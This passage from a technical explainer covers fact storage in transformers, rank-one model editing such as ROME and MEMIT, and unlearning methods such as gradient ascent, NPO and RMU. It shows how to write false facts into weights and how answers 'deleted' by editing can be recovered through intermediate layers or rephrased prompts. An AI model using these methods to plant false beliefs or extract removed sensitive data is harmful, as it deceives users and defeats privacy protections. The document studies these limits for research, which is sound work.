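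Linear maps can reveal knowledge that is missing from a model's output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the statement again. The model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time, compared with 54% for a linear map applied to its hidden state at the last mention of the subject.

A linear map's failure to recover a fact is poor evidence that the fact is gone. GPT-J's knowledge of chief executives would have looked absent by this test before anyone tried to remove it. This supports Deeb and Roger's doubts about using probes to show that unlearning has worked.

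### Several contributions to one score

Extraction also turns out to involve several parts of the model. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured what each component in Pythia 2.8B adds directly to the answer's score, and which tokens each attention head takes its contribution from. On the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component raise the score of "Italy":

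- **Subject heads** read from "Colosseum" and raise things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** read from "country" and raise many countries, whatever the subject.
- **Mixed heads** read from both.
- **MLP layers** at the end of the prompt raise many countries without favoring the right one.

Most of these contributions would not be enough on their own. "Italy" gets the highest score because it is both a country and associated with the Colosseum, so all of them raise its score. The attention-only design by Nichani and colleagues combines subjects and relations in the same way, which suggests that trained models use something like it for at least part of recall.

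Subject heads extract certain attributes of a subject even when the question is about a different attribute. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball". The model's scores for one question can therefore reflect the answer to another.

Chughtai and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A". The mechanism they found maps the subject's enriched vector to the answer and can't work in reverse. If that is right, a model that knows a fact in both directions has stored it under two keys. Deleting the association from "France" to "Paris" could leave the one from "Paris" to "France" intact. Their evidence for this is indirect, and their dataset was small and written by hand.

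### Which layers one fact needs

Most of these results are averages over many facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the layers that each individual fact requires. It used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each with 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. One was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

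They first looked for the layer at which the subject's vectors hold enough information for the model to answer. They copied the vectors for "Angela Merkel" from a given layer into all later layers, so that no later layer could change them. They took the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German" as the end of the path that builds these vectors.

Next they looked for layers the model did not need. They took replacement vectors from the same prompt with Bill Gates as the subject, for which the answer is "English". On a candidate path, each chosen layer processed Merkel's vectors and passed its output directly to the next chosen layer. At every skipped layer, the model received Gates's vectors instead. If it still answered "German", it had not needed the skipped layers.

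The search started from the token vectors and repeatedly jumped as far ahead as it could without losing the answer. In the Merkel example, jumping to layer 5 gave "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserved "German", and the next jump went to layer 8. Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end so early, to see whether the model had another way to reach the answer.

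| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path, counting the token vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

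For about a third of the facts in each model, the start of the main path also worked when joined to the end of the second path, so these facts have more than two working routes.

The model sometimes needs information from the subject at earlier stages, as well as the finished result at the end of the main path. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers only the vector from the end of that path and replaced everything before it with Gates's vectors, Llama lost the answer for 44.5% of facts and Qwen for 56.1%.

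The greedy search takes the longest possible jump at each step and never goes back to try other combinations, so it can miss second paths, and the true amount of redundancy is probably higher. But a second path only has to differ from the main one and may share layers with it, so the roughly 80% of facts that have a second path do not necessarily have an independent copy.

The depth of the second path also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the latest vectors from the path instead of Gates's, Llama's second path ended, on average, at layer 17.7 rather than 13.9, although its length hardly changed. The intervention affected only the subject's tokens, and the model processed the rest of the prompt normally, so a layer on the path might only preserve Merkel's identity for later heads that supply "German" themselves.

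The biggest uncertainty is whether models ever use these second paths without intervention. Hochman and colleagues showed that the paths work when an experimenter forces information through them, but acknowledged that the paths might play no part in ordinary recall and could be leftovers from training.

### A chain of lookups

Transformers recall a fact in several steps, so a memory that takes in a key and returns an answer in one step does not describe the process well. Defenders of the associative-memory account can reply that each step is itself a lookup. Beckmann argues that any multiplication by a weight matrix can be read this way, because each input feature retrieves a stored row of weights, and the features it retrieves can trigger further retrievals in later layers. On this reading, "Michael" and "Jordan" retrieve a representation of the person, which then retrieves "basketball".

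The reply is reasonable but hard to test. As Beckmann points out, exactly the same multiplication can be described as combining many inputs to detect a pattern, with no retrieval at all. Beckmann proposes to separate the two by measuring how far one input dominates each output. If $w_{ik}$ is the weight from input feature $i$ to output feature $k$, the measure is

$$\frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}.$$

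A value near 1 would suggest retrieval, and a value near 0 would suggest combination. The features share neurons, so they would first have to be separated. Beckmann proposes this but reports no measurements.

Even if every step is a lookup, a fact depends on several associations, some of which serve many facts. The step that recognizes Michael Jordan contributes to everything the model knows about him. Damaging that step would stop the model from recalling his sport, because the right key would no longer reach the later association with "basketball". That association would still be intact, so the fact would be suppressed, not removed, and repairing the step for one fact might bring back the others as well.

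Backup routes are harder to explain if recall is a single chain of steps, because the chain fails when any step fails. The later layers would need either their own copy of an association or another way to reach the same copy. These two possibilities have very different consequences for deletion, and the path searches do not distinguish between them.

### Known places and other routes

The first condition for clean deletion, that the association sits in a known place, holds only loosely for a trained transformer. Causal tracing and the athlete study narrow the search to a range of MLP layers at the subject's tokens, but part of the answer may come from the token vectors and the extraction heads. This spread may partly explain why the layers that causal tracing picks out are often not the best ones to edit.

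Unlearning methods that target the lookup layers have to cover all of them, and possibly the attention heads too, because clearing only some may suppress the fact without removing it.

The fourth condition, that nothing else in the network can regenerate the answer, looks harder to meet. If a second path works in ordinary runs, the model will keep giving the answer after a developer removes the main one. If the second path works only when it receives the right vectors, the model will seem to have lost the fact, but its weights will still contain a usable path to the answer. With further training, the model might learn to use that path faster than it could learn the fact from scratch.

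A single deletion would disable both paths if they depend on the same stored association, perhaps in a layer they share or in a later attention head. Hochman and colleagues intervened on activations and left the weights unchanged, so their results can't show whether the two paths share an association. A direct test would delete a fact from the layers on its main path and then repeat the search on the edited model.

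## Editing a fact by rewriting a weight matrix

Model editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for a chosen fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, treats one MLP layer as a linear memory and writes a new association into it. The edits do well on the usual tests, which check whether the model gives the new answer. A model can pass these tests while its weights still hold the old answer.

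### Deriving the edit

ROME changes only the matrix $W$ that multiplies the neurons' activations in the second step of an MLP layer. Its keys are lists of activations, as before, and its values are the vectors that the layer adds to the residual stream.

Suppose we want a model to answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France. ROME needs a key $k_*$ for France and a value $v_*$ that produces "Lyon". Meng and colleagues compute the key by running short texts that end in "France" through the model and averaging the activations at the subject's last token. The texts start with random words so that the key does not depend on what comes before the name. They find the value by using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes "Lyon" likely when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "France is a", so that the model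 still treats France as a country.

The new matrix $\hat W$ must return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise change as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the existing keys and those of $V$ are their values, the problem is

$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the existing facts, which means that $W K K^\top = V K^\top$. With the constraint added, the best fit instead satisfies

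$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a vector of Lagrange multipliers. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing $C = K K^\top$ gives

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\, (C^{-1} k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The edit is a single outer product. $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the value we want and the one the memory currently returns. The matrix $C$ measures how strongly the existing keys extend in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse steers the edit away from directions that many keys share. We don't know the full set of keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the layer's activations on Wikipedia text.

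### What the edit does to the old answer

The three-capital memory shows the effect of this weighting. "Lyon" gets its own output direction, and the new value for France is the memory's previous output with "Paris" replaced by "Lyon". A plain swap would subtract Paris's outer product and add one for Lyon under the same key. The table compares this swap with ROME's formula, giving scores in the order Paris, Warsaw, Tokyo, Lyon.

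| Key in the query | Before the edit | Plain swap | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0, 1 | 0, 0.6, 0, 1 |
| Poland | 0.6, 1, 0.8, 0 | 0, 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.23, 1, 0.8, 0.37 |
| Japan | 0, 0.8, 1, 0 | 0, 0.8, 1, 0 | 0.29, 0.8, 1, −0.29 |

Both edits produce "Lyon" for France and keep the right answers for Poland and Japan. ROME changes the scores at the Poland and Japan keys less overall, with squared changes that add up to 0.44, against 0.72 for the swap. But only the swap leaves exactly the matrix that would exist if the memory had stored Lyon from the start. After ROME's edit, "Paris" still has a score at the Poland and Japan keys.

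This happens because ROME approximately preserves the outputs at other keys, and those outputs included crosstalk from the fact it is overwriting. The leftover scores for "Paris" also equal the amounts by which Lyon's scores fall short of those from the plain swap, which links the two answers. In a memory with thousands of facts, such a trace would be much harder to read, but the edit would still fail the strictest definition of removal.

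### From one edit to ten thousand

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to insert. An edit succeeds on the original prompt if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. They repeated the test with rephrased prompts and checked whether similar subjects kept their true answers.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends the method to large batches of edits. The table gives the percentage of cases that pass each test.

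| Model and method | Edits in the model | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of one layer | 1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

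For single edits, ROME's advantage over fine-tuning is that it mostly preserves the model's answers about similar subjects. The edits were also stronger than the pass mark requires. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the true answer's by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt, but only 63 on rephrased prompts.

ROME makes one edit at a time, and each edit can disturb the ones before it. On GPT-J it worked well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. MEMIT instead solves for all the new facts together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, it drops the requirement that the memory return each new value exactly and minimizes the squared error over old and new facts. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the gaps between the wanted and current outputs, the change to a layer is

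$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ plays the role of $C$, multiplied by a constant that determines how strongly to protect the old facts.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. For each fact, it finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at the last of these layers, then edits the layers in order, starting with the lowest. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. The method recomputes the activations after editing each layer because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

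MEMIT probably owes much of its success to solving for all the facts together. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, scores on similar subjects declined steadily, as they did with ROME. But ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

These scores come from 2022 and from models that are now small, but researchers still use both methods. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgments in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, using a software toolkit's default layer and skipping causal tracing. Newer editing methods mostly try to limit the side effects or, as described earlier, extend the edit to attention. AlphaEdit (2025) estimates the directions occupied by the keys of facts that should be kept, and confines the edit as far as possible to the remaining directions. This works only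 if there are directions left. In the three-capital memory, the keys for Poland and Japan already span both dimensions, so any edit for France would also affect at least one of them.

### Editing a layer that does not hold the fact

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence about where models store facts, because edits generalized best in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified. Their comparison averaged over many facts, whereas *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared tracing and editing for each fact separately.

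"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. It scored each edit by the increase in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest increase possible. If editing works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact.

Tracing results barely helped predict how well ROME's edits would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, success was slightly lower for facts with a strong tracing effect there.

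ROME nearly always succeeds, which could leave tracing little to explain, but Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and tried other goals, including making the true answer less likely. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, so there was room for tracing to help. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%, so knowing where it located a fact was almost no help in choosing where to suppress it.

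Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have accumulated. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. But Hase and colleagues note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so where information enters the residual stream should matter.

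They also argue that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing measures which activations carry information about the answer, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights will have the most effect. The two explanations are compatible. Redundant paths through the layers could also contribute, since an edit might work through a path that is normally unnecessary.

Overriding seems the most likely main explanation because ROME searches for a vector that makes the whole network answer "Lyon", whatever the other layers add. Suppose the edited layer supplied 40% of the score for "Paris" and other layers supplied 60%. If the new value removed that layer's contribution and gave "Lyon" a score of 1, "Lyon" would outscore "Paris" by 1 to 0.6, and the edit would count as a complete success in the test. Overriding would also explain the failure at the last layer, since a change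 at the word "France" can't affect the answer if no later attention head can carry it to the end of the prompt.

Tracing is still useful, because it correctly identified MLP layers and the subject's last token as where edits work best on average. The study covers only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, but its results undermine the common practice of taking a successful edit to a layer as evidence that the layer held the old fact.

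### How one write disturbs another

Every edit also changes what the memory returns for other keys that overlap with the edited one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, work out how these changes add up over a series of ROME edits. After $n$ edits, the output at the key $k_j$ of an unrelated fact has shifted by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\, \delta_i, \qquad p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i}.$$

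Here $k_{e_i}$ is the key of edit $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the gap it had to close. The coefficient $p$ measures the overlap between two keys after whitening. In the three-capital example, $p$ is 0.37 from France to Poland and −0.29 from France to Japan, which are the changes in Lyon's scores in the table. The same formula describes the damage to earlier edits, except that only later edits affect each one. If $p$ were zero for every pair of facts, any number of edits could be made to a model without damaging other facts.

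Hu and colleagues measured $p$ in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and found overlap in every layer they examined. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. The values were closer to zero in larger models, which should therefore tolerate more edits.

Hu and colleagues call this superposition the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. Their derivation shows that overlapping keys must cause some damage, but not that they cause all of it. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes single edits that destabilize a model, more often with ROME than with MEMIT, and a slow build-up of small overlaps would not explain those. The values of $p$ also average about zero, so many shifts should cancel. The worst damage would then fall on the few facts with large overlaps, which are likely to be closely related to the edited ones.

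Fine-tuning can cause the same kind of interference. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of new facts and facts the models could already recall. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they could recall before training fell by about 15 percentage points. It did not fall when the training data contained no new facts.

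To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model which countries 10,000 invented places belong to. Some names were made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, and two more groups fell between these extremes. The more closely the model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities, the more real facts the model lost.

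| Names of the invented places | Average similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost on known facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mixed real names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed real names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Mixed real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented places, the loss rose to 39 points for the name-like places but stayed between 0 and 4 for the random identifiers. If the model had simply been running out of space, it should have lost facts in both cases.

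Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the sum of outer products. When the model takes one training step on a new fact with key $k_j$ and answer $a_j$, the score of answer $y$ for an old fact with key $k_h$ changes by

$$\eta\; v_y \cdot (v_{a_j} - \bar v_j)\; (k_j \cdot k_h),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the $v$'s are the answers' output vectors and $\bar v_j$ is their average, weighted by the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Over many new facts, the chance of forgetting an old one falls as this ratio rises:

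$$\frac{m_h}{\eta \sqrt{S_h / d}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_j (k_j \cdot k_h)^2.$$

Here $m_h$ is the old fact's margin and $d$ is the dimension of the keys. For $N$ random keys, $S_h$ is about $N/d$, so $S_h/d$ is about $N/d^2$, the same quantity that gave the noise in a simple linear memory.

The formula ranks the four groups correctly, but its numerical predictions fail if we use the similarities in the table as the overlaps. A million random identifiers would then give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while 10,000 names of any kind can give at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused much less. Perhaps all names share a component that the memory discounts, as whitening does. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative and use only the ranking.

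They also found that when they trained only the MLP layers, the model learned 94% of the new facts and forgot about as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention layers, it learned 1% and forgot little. So fine-tuning seems to write new facts mostly into the MLPs, even though attention can also store them.

Interference may only suppress a fact. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge itself may survive.

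### Reversed questions and related facts

An edit can also have too little effect. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME needs two edits to change both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". MEMIT likewise treats "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts.

The associative-memory account predicts this, because the two directions of a fact have separate keys and ROME writes under only one of them. The explanation of the reversal curse relies on the same separation.

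The edit may also fail to update facts that depend on the edited one. If Lyon were the capital of France, the French parliament would presumably meet there. But the model may recall the parliament's location through a key for the parliament, and the edit does not change that association.

An edit does change some of what the model writes about related facts. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Both prompts contained Curie's name, so both used the edited key. If the account is right, related facts should change when a question names the edited subject, but not when it depends on the edited fact without naming the subject. A few sample texts can illustrate this pattern but can't establish it.

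The edit may also change facts that should stay the same. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes ROME's key as representing only the subject, with the relation affecting only the choice of value. An edit to France's capital may therefore disturb its currency too. The penalty on changes to "France is a" limits this, but CounterFact's test for side effects would miss much of it because the test prompts are about other subjects.

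### Recovering "deleted" answers

ROME searches for a value that makes the new answer more likely, and its objective has no term for what happens to the old answer elsewhere in the network. Editing can also aim to delete a fact, by pushing the old answer's probability towards zero. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) adapted ROME and similar methods to do this and measured how often the answer could still be recovered from GPT-J and Llama-2.

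They counted an answer as recovered if it appeared among a small number of candidates, on the reasoning that a phone number on a list of ten is hardly private. Their two headline figures allow 20 candidates each but describe different kinds of access:

- With access to the model's internals, they compared the residual stream at intermediate layers with the vocabulary and collected high-scoring tokens. The deleted answer was among the candidates 38% of the time.
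- With access only to the model's outputs, they rephrased the question automatically and sampled answers. The deleted answer was among the candidates 29% of the time.

The result from intermediate layers is what we would expect if edits override facts instead of erasing them. The final output no longer contains the answer, but traces of it remain in the residual stream at those layers. Rephrasing the prompt can also recover the answer, because an edit that covers almost every wording still misses a few, and sampling enough wordings can find one of them.

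However, the 38% should again be compared with the result for a model that never learned the fact. If the answer is a country, such a model might fairly often include the right one in 20 guesses, so some of the 38% may be lucky guesses rather than facts that survived deletion. The other 62% can't all be counted as removed either, because a different method might recover some of those answers.

Patil and colleagues then changed the editing objective so that it also removed the answer from intermediate layers. Recovery from those layers fell from 38% to 2.4%, with no further damage to the model's other knowledge. That figure applies only to the kind of test the defence was designed for, and the defence gave weaker protection against others, including rephrasing. Adding rephrased prompts to the edit stopped recovery by rephrasing only when the edit was strong enough to damage other knowledge.

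ROME adds a single outer product to one matrix, so the change has a recognizable structure. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify the edited layer, and uses the edited matrix to identify which relation the edit concerned. This narrows the search for anyone trying to restore the old answer, though it does not in itself reveal that answer.

### Replacing the whole store

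A developer could avoid these leftovers by discarding the old matrix. Garcia and colleagues tried this with a method they call MLP swapping. They trained an MLP to store 16,384 facts about who wrote which book, froze it, and trained a one-layer transformer around it. To edit the facts, they trained a new MLP on the complete revised list and replaced the old one with it, without adjusting the rest of the model.

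They compared this with three editing methods after assigning new authors to 1,638 books, 10% of the total. The overall score combines accuracy on the edited facts, on rephrased prompts and on the facts that should stay the same.

| Method | Edited facts right | Unedited facts right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
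| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 |

In their introduction, Garcia and colleagues give about 30% as the low point for earlier editors, but these detailed results vary much more. ROME and MEMIT have almost the same overall score, but ROME inserted most of the new facts and destroyed nearly all the others, while MEMIT preserved the others and inserted almost none of the new ones. AlphaEdit scored 0.924 when only 2% of the facts were changed, which suggests that interference grows quickly as edits accumulate.

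The comparison favors swapping because the other editors were built for pretrained models with many layers, and Garcia and colleagues had to adapt them to a single densely packed layer. When they repeated the test with an MLP twice as wide, constructed by formula, the best of the other editors scored 0.847 at the same 10%, while swapping still scored above 0.98.

The main advantage for removing knowledge is that the new MLP starts from scratch. If its training list leaves out a fact, and nobody can infer it from the rest of the list, the new MLP holds no information about it. None of the weight-update methods can guarantee this. The rest of the transformer could still hold information about the fact, because it was trained alongside the old MLP. In other experiments, Garcia and colleagues saw signs that attention had helped to store the facts when it was allowed to. They tested whether the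 swapped model gave the new authors, but didn't test whether anyone could recover the old ones.

The method also depends on a model built for it. Garcia and colleagues knew every fact in the MLP and could list all the ones to keep. No such list exists for a pretrained language model, and its MLPs do much more than store facts, so a developer who discarded an MLP could not specify its replacement.

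## What fine-tuning to forget leaves in the weights

Nobody can swap out the facts in an ordinary pretrained model, so most unlearning methods train the model further. The training loss is meant to make the model worse on a forget set and, usually, to preserve its performance on a retain set. These losses measure the model's outputs or activations rather than the stored association, so training can reduce the loss without removing the fact.

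### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the method minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Developers usually add the ordinary loss on the retain set, multiplied by a constant, which turns the method into gradient difference.

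In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain the idea behind gradient ascent, which is that training lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it again should roughly undo the training. Sree Shankar and colleagues disagree, arguing that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path rather than back along the old one.

The single-matrix memory shows how the paths differ. Suppose softmax turns its scores into probabilities $p_y$. One step of gradient ascent on a fact with key $k$ and answer $a$ then changes the matrix by

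$$\Delta W = -\eta \Big[(1 - p_a)\, v_a - \sum_{y \neq a} p_y\, v_y\Big] k^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first term subtracts a little of the fact's outer product, as a clean deletion would. The second writes wrong answers under the same key, and because the probabilities sum to one, it adds exactly as much as the first takes away. By the time gradient ascent has subtracted all of Warsaw from the three-capital memory, it has stored an equal amount of other answers under Poland's key.

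Once $p_a$ is close to zero, every further step subtracts the same full amount, so Warsaw's score keeps falling, past the level it would have in a memory that had never stored it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues blame this constant subtraction for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model soon produces gibberish for every prompt.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw the collapse on TOFU, a benchmark with invented biographies of 200 authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all the authors, makes it unlearn some of them, and compares its outputs with those of a model never trained on the ones to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the comparison model at the sixth training step and then moved rapidly away. A developer would have to stop at the closest point, but the researchers found no pattern in when it comes.

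### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) fixes the collapse by making the push fade. It adapts a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but keeps only the rejected ones. If $\pi_0$ is the model before unlearning, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

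Its gradient on each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{2\, \pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_0^\beta}.$$

This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.18 by the time the answer has a tenth of its original probability. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

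When models were trained to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain loss both preserved most of the model's other abilities and produced outputs that a statistical test could not distinguish from the comparison model's. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but got the details wrong.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) improves behavior, but for each example it pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent. The main difference is that its updates shrink once the answer has become unlikely. Any part of the association that remains at that point has little effect on the loss.

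### Representation misdirection

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores the answer and works on the residual stream. Li and colleagues choose a layer and a random direction $u$, and minimize

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the stream at that layer, $h_0(x)$ is its value in the original model, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term pushes the stream towards the same meaningless vector $c\,u$ on all hazardous text, and the second keeps it close to $h_0(x)$ on ordinary text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the changes as confined to a small window of MLP layers, and criticizes them for ignoring which features of the text carry the hazardous knowledge.

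RMU corrupts the key. Later layers receive $c\,u$ instead of a representation of the subject, so they look up nothing useful. Any association stored in those layers is still there, because RMU doesn't train them. RMU might erase something in the layers it does train, but erasing it doesn't lower the loss.

### Stored values and the route to them

Existing unlearning benchmarks test only outputs, so their scores can't show which of these things happened, as *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out. Two studies led by Yihuai Hong looked at the weights and activations instead.

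Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten familiar concepts each, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They then put parts of the original model back, five layers at a time, to see which parts restored its answers. If $D$ is the average squared distance from the original model's output scores, their measure of recovery is

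$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

which is 1 if the original scores return completely.

When Hong, Zou and colleagues restored the MLP neurons' output vectors, which are usually thought to hold the values, recovery was below 0.001 in every layer of both models. When they restored how strongly the neurons fired in the last two or three layers, recovery was 0.8 or more. Attention outputs also seemed to matter at first, but their contribution fell to about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo when the researchers blocked their effect on downstream neurons. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the stored knowledge unchanged and alters how the model retrieves it.

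The first result supports that conclusion better than the second. The original model had already recalled the answer by the time it produced the activations copied into the last layers, so the answer would probably return whatever unlearning had done to the weights in earlier layers. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* shows that in classifiers, adjusting only the final layer can bring accuracy on the forgotten data close to zero while leaving the features below it untouched.

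Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, measured the stored values directly. They searched the same two models for output vectors whose top-scoring vocabulary tokens clearly belong to one concept. One such vector promotes "Harry", "Hog" and "Row". They kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about that concept much more than its answers about others, which left 285. After unlearning each concept, they checked whether its vector had changed.

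The table gives results for LLaMA. The overlap is between the vector's top 200 tokens before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns show how similar the wording of the model's answers is before and after, measured by BLEU, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Similarity of vector (cosine) | Overlap of top tokens | Answers on the concept | Answers on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
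| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise in the one vector | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The first three methods changed the answers drastically but barely changed the vectors. They also changed answers about unrelated concepts almost as much as answers about the target. Some of that change may only be in style, because BLEU counts any rewording as a change. Damaging the single vector was far more selective, but much of the original wording about the concept remained, so the rest of the knowledge must be stored elsewhere.

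A fact spread across many neurons could be removed from a layer even if every neuron's output vector keeps a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its original. In a linear memory with 10,000 random facts, subtracting one of them perfectly changes each neuron's output vector by about 1% of its length, which leaves a cosine similarity above 0.9999. High similarity is stronger evidence that knowledge remains when a vector is largely devoted to one broad concept, which is the kind of concept Hong, Yu and colleagues selected. RMU's score is weak evidence if the vectors lie outside the few layers RMU trains.

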